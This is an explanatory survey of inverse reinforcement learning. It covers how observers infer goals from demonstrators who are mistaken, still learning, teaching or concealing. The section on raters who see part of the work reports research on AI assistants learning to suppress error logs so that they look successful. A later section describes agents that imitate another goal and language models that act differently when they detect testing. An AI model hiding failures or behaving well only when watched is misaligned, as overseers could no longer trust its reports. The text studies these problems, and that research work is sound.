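If the café keeps irregular hours and he guesses afresh each morning whether it is open, his walks add up to good evidence. If he once heard that it had shut down and never checked, the probability is still 0.71 after five hundred walks. Looking at the street helps more than observing more walks. If the near café has its door open and customers in the window, he can hardly think it is closed as he passes, and the probability rises back to about 0.90 after a single walk.

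Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider two reasons why choices can mislead an observer. People may be ignorant of their options, and their preferences can shift as a reward gets closer. Giles and Chan describe their work as a way of learning from demonstrators who follow various models taken from psychology. Ignorance and shifting preferences can lead to the same behavior. A man who sets out for the far café but stops at the near one may have just discovered that it is open, or he may have known all along and given in to the smell of bread. He prefers the near café in the first case, but in the second he preferred the far one when he left home, and the observer has to decide which preference to count. If he uses the street every day, ignorance is the less likely explanation.

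### Planning with the wrong map

The value of an action depends on where the demonstrator expects it to lead, so the observer should use the transition function the demonstrator plans with. If the demonstrator is mistaken about how the world works, even an observer who knows the true transition function will be wrong to use it.

Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny error in the transition function, like one in the discount factor, can ruin the inferred reward. In the example of the agent that moves between A and B, suppose the true reward is the habit reward, γ is 0.9, and a move from A to B fails one time in a hundred. The observer thinks that moves always work, and infers the habit reward plus the extra rewards from the discount factor example: 900 for each attempt to enter B, −100 for staying there and −1,000 for leaving. These extra rewards would cancel if moves always worked. But a failed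 attempt earns 900 with no later penalty, so each attempt followed by an immediate return gains 9 on average. The best policy for the inferred reward is therefore to go back and forth forever, even though the true reward favours settling in B.

Here too, a sensible limit on the candidate rewards may exclude such enormous rewards, but ordinary false beliefs mislead IRL even without them. Reddy and colleagues simulated a demonstrator that misunderstood how its moves worked on a grid. Standard IRL, which used the real transition function, failed to learn the demonstrator's reward. When they first estimated the transition function the demonstrator believed in and gave IRL that instead, it recovered the reward accurately.

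They also tested their method on twelve people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The players often crashed, and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm searched for the physics settings under which their key presses made the most sense, and arrived at a slower game than the real one. A computer then worked out where each player expected the craft to go and chose the thrust that would take it there in the real game. With this help the players landed more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

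Researchers cannot directly observe what a player believes about the physics, so Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as evidence that their estimate of those beliefs is accurate. This evidence is indirect. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would also help a player who understood the physics perfectly but was slow with the keys.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

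If the man thinks the near café is open with probability p, and values a coffee there at v and a closed café at nothing, then going there is worth pv to him. This value is 2 if he gives the café an even chance of being open and values the coffee at 4, and it is also 2 if he is certain the café is open and values the coffee at 2. He would choose the same way against any alternative in both cases, so an observer who sees only such choices can learn pv but not p or v separately.

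Something else has to fix p or v. A friend could offer the man a choice between a pound if the near café is open and a pound if a coin lands heads. If he takes the first bet, he thinks the café is more likely open than not. This works because the observer already knows that he wants the pound.

Reddy and colleagues likewise estimate the demonstrator's beliefs from tasks whose rewards they know, and only then infer goals in other tasks. They say their algorithm could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the right beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. In their grid experiment, an existing algorithm that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than their two-stage method. They connect this with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since beliefs are part of how someone decides.

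Even when the rewards are known, one task is not enough to identify the demonstrator's beliefs. A player who always heads for the same landing site might believe that every key leads there, and this absurd belief would explain any key press. The game's nine landing sites make such a belief easier to rule out, because one set of beliefs has to explain the approach to all of them. Limiting the possible beliefs in advance also helps. In some simulations, Reddy and colleagues allowed for a demonstrator who confused one action with another, but not for one who expected an outcome that no action could produce.

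The method also assumes that beliefs stay the same, that they carry over from the known tasks to the unknown ones, and that the demonstrator acts nearly optimally given what it believes. Any of these assumptions can fail. For example, a player who crashes on purpose for fun will appear to misunderstand gravity. The estimated beliefs were also simple, with at most seven numbers in the continuous tasks. Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways of choosing among the beliefs that fit the demonstrator's behavior.

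### Options the demonstrator never considered

A shopper buys the dearer of two packets of peanuts because its bright wrapping is the only one he notices. An observer who thinks he compared both will infer that he likes bright wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use this example to show that the observer needs to know the choice set, which contains the options a person actually chose from. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the probability of choosing c from the set C is

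P(c | R, C) = exp(β G(c)) / Σ exp(β G(c′))

where G is an option's return and the sum runs over all options c′ in C. An option the person never considered still adds to the sum if the observer puts it there.

The woman on her way to the village wants to walk as little as possible. She knows the road, which takes 10 steps, and a track round the wood, which takes 14. She doesn't know about a field path that takes 8 steps or a footbridge that shortens the walk to 6. She takes the road. With β = 1 and even prior odds, an observer compares "likes short walks", which gives −1 per step, with "likes long walks", which gives +1.

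| Routes the observer thinks she chose from | Probability that she likes short walks |
| --- | --- |
| Road and track | 0.98 |
| Road, track, field path and footbridge | 0.47 |
| Road, field path and footbridge | 0.02 |

The last observer is almost certain of the opposite of the truth, because the road is the longest route on that list. Adding the track back to the list makes this observer unsure instead.

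Freedman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on four grids with patches of lava. They drew random choice sets for a simulated person and a robot, and measured how much reward the robot lost by using its own choice set instead of the person's.

| Robot's list, compared with the person's | Who has the best option | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some options missing | Both | 0.04 |
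| Extra options | Both | −0.04 |
| Some missing, others added | Both | −0.001 |
| Extra options | Robot only | 0.23 |
| Some missing, others added | Robot only | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors in the list did no harm. The average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, the worst of which lost 24.7. The first two rows mirror each other exactly because, as Freedman and colleagues prove, swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain if the person would make the same choice from either list.

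Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who is unsure should include too many options rather than too few. A long list normally contains something worse than what the person chose, which keeps the inference from reversing completely. This works only if the person considered at least two options. The shopper noticed only one packet, so the observer's longer list leads to the wrong conclusion about him. Freedman and colleagues also tried a less random case, in which the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot's list had one extra route, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and that addition alone caused a loss of 0.67.

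The observer can sometimes detect an error in the list. If the woman takes the track one morning and the track isn't on the list, the observer knows the list is incomplete. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a robot in this position fall back on some safe default behaviour.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

A beginner's knowledge changes during the recording, and this can help the observer. In an example by Giles and Chan, someone chooses between two actions, one of which usually produces an apple and the other a banana. If the outcome is instead completely random whichever action they choose, a demonstrator who knows this chooses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they like.

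A beginner who doesn't know what the actions do will react to the results. Suppose the first action produces an apple, and the beginner values their favourite fruit at 1 and the other fruit at −1. At β = 1, someone who prefers apples repeats the action with probability 0.73, and someone who prefers bananas repeats it with probability 0.27. The beginner's choice is therefore evidence of which fruit they prefer, even though it is based on a mistaken belief about the actions.

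In Giles and Chan's simulations, learners revealed more about the reward than demonstrators with fixed policies in several settings, including one designed so that a fixed policy would be the same under all the candidate rewards. On a 5 × 5 grid, the learner was more informative when choices were noisy (β = 2) and less informative when they were reliable (β = 10).

The observer has to know whether the demonstrator is learning. Each of the 25 candidate rewards on the grid started with a probability of 4 per cent. After 181 recordings of a learner, an observer who assumed a fixed policy still gave the true reward barely more than 4 per cent. Mistaking a fixed policy for a learner's was about as bad. But a rough idea of how the demonstrator learns was often enough. Each learner had a setting between 0 and 1 for how far it relied on later rewards when judging an earlier action. When this was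 set to 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent.

The earliest recordings were the most misleading to an observer who assumed a fixed policy. Giles and Chan conclude that this justifies the common approach of letting people practise before recording begins. But for one kind of learner, the early recordings were also the most informative to an observer with the right model, so recording only after practice can lose the best evidence. These results all come from simulated learners, and real beginners may not follow any of the learning rules tested.

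Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that the demonstrator is a learner that either approaches a Boltzmann-rational policy or has "no regret". No regret means that the learner's average shortfall from the best fixed policy shrinks towards zero. For each kind of learner, they prove guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

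### Information missing from the record

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give an example in which doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. The hospital's dataset doesn't include blood pressure. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational doctors with β = 1 infers that B's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, higher than A's, and that a quarter of the treatments were mistakes. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues point out that the data fit equally well if every doctor chose the right treatment. Someone who relied on the inferred reward would give B to the patients who need A.

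One method assumes the doctors chose well and estimates how much information the records must be missing for their treatments to look nearly optimal. It first runs ordinary IRL on the recorded data. It then freezes the resulting reward function and gives each patient an adjustment, which raises or lowers the reward of particular treatments when the patient's recorded measurements fall in a certain range. The adjustment stands in for whatever the doctor saw that wasn't recorded, and the recorded measurements are left unchanged. A penalty keeps the adjustments as small as possible, and their average size is the measure of missing information.

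Benac and colleagues checked this measure on navigation tasks where they knew what was hidden. It was 1.2 and 1.1 in two tasks where one hidden fact determined the route, and 2.7 in a task with two such facts. They then hid varying amounts of information in a cancer simulator and in MIMIC-IV, a database of intensive care records. The intensive care patients had low blood pressure, and at each step their doctors chose a drug that raises it, fluids, both or neither.

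| Data | What the algorithm sees | Treatments matched by ordinary IRL | Treatments matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 94% | 98% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two tissue measurements | 92% | 97% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | Time only | 88% | 96% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63% | 89% | 5.63 |
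| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55% | 91% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.66 |

The adjustments grow as more useful information goes missing. The weak predictors made almost no difference in intensive care, so the measure seems to depend on what matters for the decision, not on the number of columns in the dataset.

The algorithm fits each patient's adjustment to that patient's own treatments, so the higher match rates don't show that it could predict how a doctor will treat someone new. The method also can't distinguish missing information from doctors' mistakes or differing aims, because it assumes good doctors with a shared goal. Even with all recorded features included, the adjustment for the intensive care data was still 5.63. Benac and colleagues mention bedside assessments as something the database may lack, but the doctors' personal habits could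 produce the same number.

Economists have long made a similar assumption, that the analyst sees only part of what the person sees. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this lets them treat behaviour that looks random as optimal. If the hidden part adds to the value of each action a random amount drawn from a bell-like distribution called extreme value, the choice probabilities have the same exponential form as those of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The same formula can therefore describe a doctor who makes careless mistakes or one who chooses optimally using information the analyst lacks.

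The standard economic model also treats the hidden amounts as independent from one choice to the next. That may be reasonable for a passing mood, but a patient's blood pressure can stay low for hours, and the man's belief that the café has shut down can last for years. Hidden information also doesn't cover false beliefs. Economists often take the shortcut of assuming that people's expectations match what happens on average, which separates preferences from beliefs by ruling out mistaken beliefs.

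### Raters who see part of the work

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. The training algorithm is the observer, and the rater who makes the choices is the demonstrator. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what the algorithm learns if it assumes that the rater saw everything when the rater saw only part.

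In one example, an AI assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. The rater reads only the log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as no attempt. A rater who sees such a log assigns probability q to the assistant having hidden a failure. The numbers below use q = 0.3 and a penalty of 5 for hiding an error.

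| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value to the rater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Installation worked | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −9 | −2 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The rater values the silent log at 0.3 × (−9) + 0.7 × 1 = −2. If an installation works half the time, an open attempt is worth 3.5 on average, and one that hides errors is worth 1. But the attempt that hides errors appears worth 4.5 to the rater, so the algorithm learns to prefer it. The algorithm infers that the rater dislikes visible errors more than hidden ones, which is the reverse of the rater's actual preference. Lang and colleagues show that, for a penalty r, this happens whenever q is below 5/(5 + r), which is 0.5 here.

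A more suspicious rater can cause a different error. If the installation works only one time in five, the best choice is to stop after the drivers. But at q = 0.7 the rater values the silent log at −6, because stopping looks like a hidden failure. An open attempt is worth −1 on average and looks better to the rater than any other option, so the assistant learns to try an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. At q = 0.3 it learns to hide errors again. When success is this unlikely, no value of q leads it to stop.

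Lang and colleagues call the first error deceptive inflation, in which the system looks better than the best policy would because it makes the rater overestimate its work more. The second is overjustification, in which the system reduces the rater's underestimation but does worse work than the best policy would. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, any policy that looks best to the rater but isn't the best shows at least one of these errors, provided the best policy doesn't look equally good.

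The obvious fix is to give the algorithm the rater's observations and beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four cases where ordinary RLHF had chosen a suboptimal policy. With this information, the algorithm found the best policy in three cases, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. They also proved that if the rater's choices and beliefs together determine the value of every course of events, up to a constant, then a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. But someone still has to specify those beliefs, which differ between raters, and in a complicated environment people don't have beliefs about every detail.

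Lang and colleagues report that Denison and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024) document in detail similar deceptive behaviour in trained language models when raters have a partial view or little time.

Even if we know exactly what the rater believes, we can't always infer what the rater wants. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. An algorithm could assign a very high value to success with suppressed errors and a low value to ordinary success, agree with every choice the rater makes, and still train the assistant to hide its failures. Showing the rater the commands as well as the log would let the rater distinguish the two kinds of success.

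## Recognising demonstrators who teach, perform or conceal

A father can tie his daughter's shoes in a few seconds on the way out of the door. When he wants her to learn, he goes slowly, makes the loops too big and repeats the hard part. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of demonstration as combining instrumental planning, which aims to change the world (here, by getting the shoes tied), with belief-directed planning, which aims to change what an observer thinks.

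Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a simple model of a teacher that adds a second term to the reward for each step:

r′ = r + κ × (rise in the probability the observer gives to the true reward function)

The constant κ measures how much the demonstrator cares about teaching. If the slow method earns the father 2 fewer units of reward but raises the probability his daughter assigns to the right answer by 0.4, he uses it when κ is above 5. At κ = 0 he acts as if nobody were watching, and the keyhole assumption holds.

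Like teachers, performers and concealers care what the observer thinks, but the belief they want to produce may be false. The orchard worker who thins carefully while the manager walks by is performing, because he wants to look diligent. A poker player who sighs over a good hand is concealing its strength.

### Moving efficiently and moving legibly

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found that a movement can be just what an observer expects and still be a poor clue to its goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) defines motion as predictable if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect, and as legible if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

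In their model, the observer expects efficient movement, and the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost. Suppose a man crosses a field towards a hedge 10 metres away with two gates in it, 4 metres apart. He starts opposite the point midway between them and wants the right-hand gate. For each gate, the observer adds the distance he has walked to the straight line that remains, and subtracts the straight line from his starting point. The result is the detour he would be making if that gate were his goal. (This counts only the shortest way on from where he is, which keeps the arithmetic short.)

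| Position halfway across | Detour if right gate | Detour if left gate | Probability of right gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 metre right of centre, on the straight line | 0 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 3 metres right of centre | 0.73 | 2.70 | 0.88 |

The man walks 0.73 metres further than he needs to, which raises the probability the observer assigns to the right gate from 0.68 to 0.88. The exaggeration works because the observer assumes he is trying to walk efficiently.

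Dragan and colleagues tested the distinction by showing videos to 432 people recruited online. Each video showed a person's hand, the hand of a two-armed robot called HERB, or a moving point reaching for one of two objects that stood close together. Some participants imagined the path they expected and then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

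On average, participants rated the efficient path 0.8 points closer to what they expected than the legible path. The legible path scored 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and correctness, against 5.73 for the efficient path and 2.5 for random guessing. Both differences were statistically significant but small, since the choice of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in either measure. For HERB, the supposedly efficient path wasn't the one people expected. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each described a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Legibility therefore depends on an observer's idea of efficient movement, which is uncertain.

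Exaggeration also helps only up to a limit. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 297 people seven versions of the moving point's path. Legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people who saw only the first half of the movement, the most exaggerated version left viewers less confident than the moderate one and more likely to think the point was heading for neither object. An observer that includes "something else" among its candidates could make the same mistake about a teacher who exaggerates too much.

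### Showing a task and doing it

People who demonstrate a task exaggerate too. In 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, modelled a teacher who chooses a trajectory j according to how strongly it would point an ordinary IRL observer to the true reward function R:

P(j | R) ∝ P_observer(R | j)^α

The larger α is, the more the teacher favours the most informative trajectory. They illustrate this with someone teaching the concept "even numbers" by example. The sets {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202} are equally likely if the teacher draws even numbers at random, but a pupil who sees the first will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

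In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route pointed less towards the alternatives. The showing group took that route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the doing group, even though the end of each trajectory revealed the goal. For the third goal, the model predicted no difference, but the showing group swerved more often, possibly to signal that they were now heading straight for it.

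The second experiment, with 58 people, used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. White tiles were always safe. People who were showing tended to visit several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops over them. They returned to a square they had already visited 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for people who were only doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much people will sacrifice to teach.

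Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of recordings to a standard IRL algorithm that does not model teaching. It came closer to the true reward function when it learned from people who were showing. This is encouraging for an observer who fails to notice that a demonstrator is teaching. But the researchers had constrained the algorithm so that no colour could have a positive reward. Without that constraint, it might have inferred from the loops that orange tiles have a positive reward.

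### When the best performance is a poor demonstration

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats teaching and learning as a game played by a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The reward depends on what the person wants, so if she wants coffee, the robot aims to get coffee for her, not for itself. No separate reward for teaching is needed, because the person gains whenever the robot understands her better.

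The paper's main example is a person who makes two office supplies and then leaves a robot to make many more. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She can make two of one kind or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and the outcomes are as follows.

| What she makes | Worth to her | What the robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
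| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5, act on the average of that range, 0.25, and make only staples. By taking the robot into account, she gives up 0.02 on her own turn but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

In general, making two staples brings her 92(1 − θ), and making one of each brings her 51. She should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert acting alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumes she is acting like that expert will infer that θ is exactly 0.5. This may be slightly wrong, but it leads the robot to do what she wants, although it would mislead someone who needed to know her preference itself.

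The paper also compares the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, with 500 random reward functions. The expert demonstrator went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there. In the example the paper illustrates, the instructive demonstrator visited both areas of high reward. With either 3 or 10 reward features, the robot inferred the reward more accurately from the instructive demonstrations and lost less reward when it acted on what it had inferred. The robot used ordinary maximum entropy IRL, which does not assume that the demonstrator is teaching.

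These demonstrations came from an algorithm that knew how the robot learned, which human teachers usually don't. The instructive demonstrator also did best when the robot expected it to be moderately noisy, since a near-perfect demonstrator would take the same path under many different rewards. The paper proves only that in some games the best demonstration differs from the best performance.

### Which misreading costs more

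An observer who knows that a demonstrator is teaching can draw stronger conclusions from what the demonstrator does. Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement, wants to learn whether it may also walk on the grass, and sees a person take the pavement. If grass is allowed, someone who is only trying to get somewhere takes each route half the time, so a robot that started with even odds should now give a probability of 0.67 to grass being forbidden. A teacher would have walked on the grass to show that it was allowed, so if the person is teaching, the grass must be forbidden. A robot that mistakes an ordinary walker for a teacher will therefore be certain that the grass is forbidden, and if the grass is actually allowed, it will reach this wrong conclusion half the time.

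The same problem arises when neither reading gives certainty. Suppose an action has a likelihood of 0.8 under goal 1 and 0.2 under goal 2 for someone just doing the task, and 0.95 and 0.05 for someone teaching. From even odds, one such action supports goal 1 with probability

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

if the observer reads it literally, and

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95

if the observer reads it as teaching. Suppose there is one other action, which favours goal 2 to the same degree. The last column below scores each report by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true goal. A perfect report scores 0, and giving both goals 0.5 scores −0.69.

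| What the demonstrator is doing | How the observer reads it | Confidence | How often right | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaching | As teaching | 0.95 | 95% | −0.20 |
| Teaching | Literally | 0.80 | 95% | −0.29 |
| Just doing the task | Literally | 0.80 | 80% | −0.50 |
| Just doing the task | As teaching | 0.95 | 80% | −0.64 |

An observer who assumes a teacher is simply doing the task will be too cautious in drawing conclusions. Mistaking an ordinary worker for a teacher makes the observer overconfident, and little more accurate than someone guessing.

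Milli and Dragan proved that the four cases come in this order, apart from possible ties, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. The observer who expects teaching responds as well as possible to a teacher, so with a teacher they do at least as well as the literal observer. A teacher chooses actions to help the literal observer, so the literal observer does at least as well with a teacher as with someone just doing the task. The literal observer responds as well as possible to someone just doing the task, so with that person they do at least as well as the observer who expects teaching. The proof holds even if the teacher is imperfect, as long as they improve on ordinary behaviour.

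The literal reading therefore has the better worst case. But the theorem doesn't settle which reading is better on average, because teachers' actions are more informative to begin with. In the table, misreading a teacher loses 0.09 and misreading someone doing the task loses 0.14, so the observer should prefer the teaching model only if the demonstrator is more than about 60 per cent likely to be teaching. In another game, misreading the teacher could lose more than misreading someone doing the task. An observer who can't tell whether the demonstrator is teaching may also average the likelihoods from the two models. If the two models are equally likely, the averages are 0.875 and 0.125, and a single action favouring goal 1 gives it a probability of 0.88.

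Milli and Dragan then tested both readings on the recordings from the coloured-tile experiment, where the observer had to pick the right reward function out of eight. Reading ordinary behaviour as teaching did significantly worse than reading teaching literally, as the theorem predicts. The literal observer also did slightly better than the one that expected teaching even when people had been asked to teach. The theorem doesn't predict this second result, and the difference wasn't significant.

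One reason is that the teaching model was a better description than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the observer that assumed teaching fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal observer's hardly changed. But the observer that assumed teaching would still have been the more accurate of the two, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways as well. A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better but didn't improve the inferences.

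One model can predict behaviour better than another yet infer goals worse, as in the grid experiments by Shah and colleagues. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, restated here as a choice between a road, a path and a track. Of three people with goal 1, two take the road and one takes the path. Of six people with goal 2, two take the path and four take the track. The two models agree about goal 1 but differ about goal 2.

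| | Path under goal 1 | Path under goal 2 | Track under goal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second model | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model makes the nine choices four times as probable as the second does. But it gives the path the same probability under either goal, so for the three people who took that path, it assigns a probability of 1/2 to each true goal and 1/8, or 0.125, to all three together. The second model assigns all three together a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 0.148.

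Human observers may handle teaching better than these algorithms do. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues showed people recordings and told them that the demonstrator either had or had not meant to communicate. People learned more when the demonstrator really had been showing the task, and also when they believed so. Perhaps they have a better idea of what a teacher would do than an algorithm gets from the formula with κ.

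### When the demonstrator has something to hide

A misread teacher at least wants the observer to find the right answer. Suppose instead that an agent with goal 2 gains by passing for one with goal 1, and acts exactly as an agent with goal 1 would. The action that had likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 now has a likelihood of 0.8 under both goals. Three such actions leave a correct observer at

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.8³) = 0.50

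while an observer who trusts the demonstrator reports

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.98.

Economists who study signalling call this pooling, meaning that agents of different kinds send the same signal. The correct observer learns nothing by watching for longer, because both goals now lead to the same actions, while the trusting observer becomes more confident in a false conclusion.

The observer usually doesn't know whether such an agent would imitate. Let m be the probability that an agent with goal 2 imitates in all three actions. The likelihood of the three actions under goal 2 is then m × 0.8³ + (1 − m) × 0.2³.

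| Probability m of imitation | Goal 1 after three such actions | Limit if the agent keeps acting as goal 1 predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The observer's confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + m), where m is the chance of imitation. Even if that chance is one in ten, the observer can never be more than 91 per cent sure. The man's daily walks were limited as evidence in the same way, because he might have believed that the near café had shut down. Three actions bring the observer close to the limit, so after that, finding out about m helps more than watching further.

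Dragan notes in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) that the mathematics of legibility also extends to deception. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Liu, Yang and colleagues measured how well a goal-recognition program and 69 people could identify the true reward of agents designed to hide it. The program and the people identified it less reliably than they did an honest agent's reward, although it became clearer as the deceptive agents took more actions.

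### Signs that the audience matters

One way to detect imitation is to watch in situations where an imitator would lose more than he gains. Suppose an orchard owner will renew a worker's contract if he thins every branch carefully while the owner watches. Renewal is worth 30 to the worker. A worker who only wants to get home loses 2 on each branch he thins carefully, and one who cares about large apples still loses 1, because careful work tires him. If the owner watches 10 branches, the first worker loses 20 to gain 30, so both workers thin carefully and the owner can't tell them apart. If the owner watches 20, the first worker would lose 40, so only the second thins carefully. If the owner watches more than 30, the second worker gives up as well.

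The owner therefore needs a test between 15 and 30 branches long, and has to know roughly what the contract is worth to each kind of worker and how burdensome the work is for them. If the first worker has debts, unknown to the owner, that make the contract worth 100 to him, he will pass the 20-branch test too. A longer test won't always help, because a skilled worker may thin carefully without losing any time, whatever he cares about.

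Another way is to compare observed behaviour with incidental records, which the demonstrator left without an audience in mind, such as the number of apples on branches that nobody inspects. If we call the actions that favour goal 1 "goal-1 actions", the likelihoods used above give these frequencies:

| Demonstrator | Goal-1 actions when watched | Goal-1 actions when unwatched |
| --- | --- | --- |
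| Has goal 1 and ignores the audience | 80% | 80% |
| Has goal 1 and teaches | 95% | 80% |
| Has goal 2 and imitates goal 1 | 80% | 20% |

A difference between the watched and unwatched records doesn't prove that the demonstrator is hiding something, since a teacher also acts differently when nobody is there to learn. The observer can distinguish a teacher from an imitator by the goal that the unwatched behaviour supports. A teacher's unwatched behaviour supports the same goal as before, but less strongly, while an imitator's supports a different goal. If the observer assigns goal 1 a probability of 0.50 after any number of watched actions, a single unwatched goal-1 action raises it to 0.80.

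This comparison needs records made in similar conditions. The branches nobody inspects may get less sun and have fewer apples to thin, or the worker may reach them at the end of the day, when he is tired. The owner could reduce this problem by choosing at random which rows to visit. The teacher's difference of 15 points reaches two standard errors only after about 40 actions of each kind, although a few are usually enough to expose the imitator.

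The demonstrator must also believe that no one will see the second record. A worker who expects the owner to count the apples later will thin every row carefully, so the two records will agree even though both show behaviour meant for the owner. Language models may also recognise a test meant to look like ordinary use and act as if they are being observed. When the records agree, the observer has to ask whether the demonstrator could have known about both.

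To help set m, the observer can also ask what the demonstrator would gain if the observer got the goal wrong. A stranger crossing a field gains nothing from a false belief about which gate he wants, so m might be 0.01, and three actions can justify a probability of 0.98. A worker whose contract depends on seeming careful has an obvious reason to imitate. If m is 0.5 for him, the same three actions justify only 0.66.

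But a motive to mislead is weak evidence that a particular person is misleading. The careful worker also wants the contract, and may exaggerate his care so that the owner notices it. An observer who treats every motive as proof of concealment will distrust the people who are trying hardest to be clear. The observer may also miss a motive, because what an agent gains from a false belief depends on its goals, which the observer is still trying to infer. For example, someone who has bet on which gate the man will use might pay him to mislead onlookers, and the observer couldn't learn this from the field or the gates.

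## Gathering evidence that separates the remaining goals, and acting on what stays unclear

After these checks, several goals may still fit everything the observer has seen. If watching longer can't separate them, the observer has to either see the agent in a different situation or act without knowing which goal is right.

### A second situation

The agent that moves between A and B behaves the same with the habit reward as with the deposit reward. Suppose the observer lets it make a single choice, and the agent knows that everything ends afterwards. Later rewards then don't count, as if γ were 0. Starting in A, an agent with the habit reward still moves with probability 0.80. An agent with the deposit reward would lose 9.22 by moving and could never collect the reward for leaving B, so it moves with probability 0.0005. If the agent moves, the odds in favour of the habit reward are multiplied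 by about 1,600. If it stays, the odds shift by a factor of 5 towards the deposit reward, and staying in three such trials shifts them by a factor of 125.

Cao and colleagues proved a general version of this for two entropy-maximising agents that have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition functions, and for one agent in two such situations. If the situations differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to a constant added to every reward.

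The proof uses the fact that one policy leaves one free number per state, the state's value. Let v be the values in the first situation and ṽ those in the second, with the same mark on everything else that belongs to the second. Both policies must come from the same reward, so for every state and action

λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) = λ log π̃(a | s) + ṽ(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′ | s, a) ṽ(s′)

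The observer knows everything here except the values. With 10 states and 5 actions, this gives 50 linear equations in 20 unknowns. The equations can never determine the constant, but they determine the rest if the situations differ enough.

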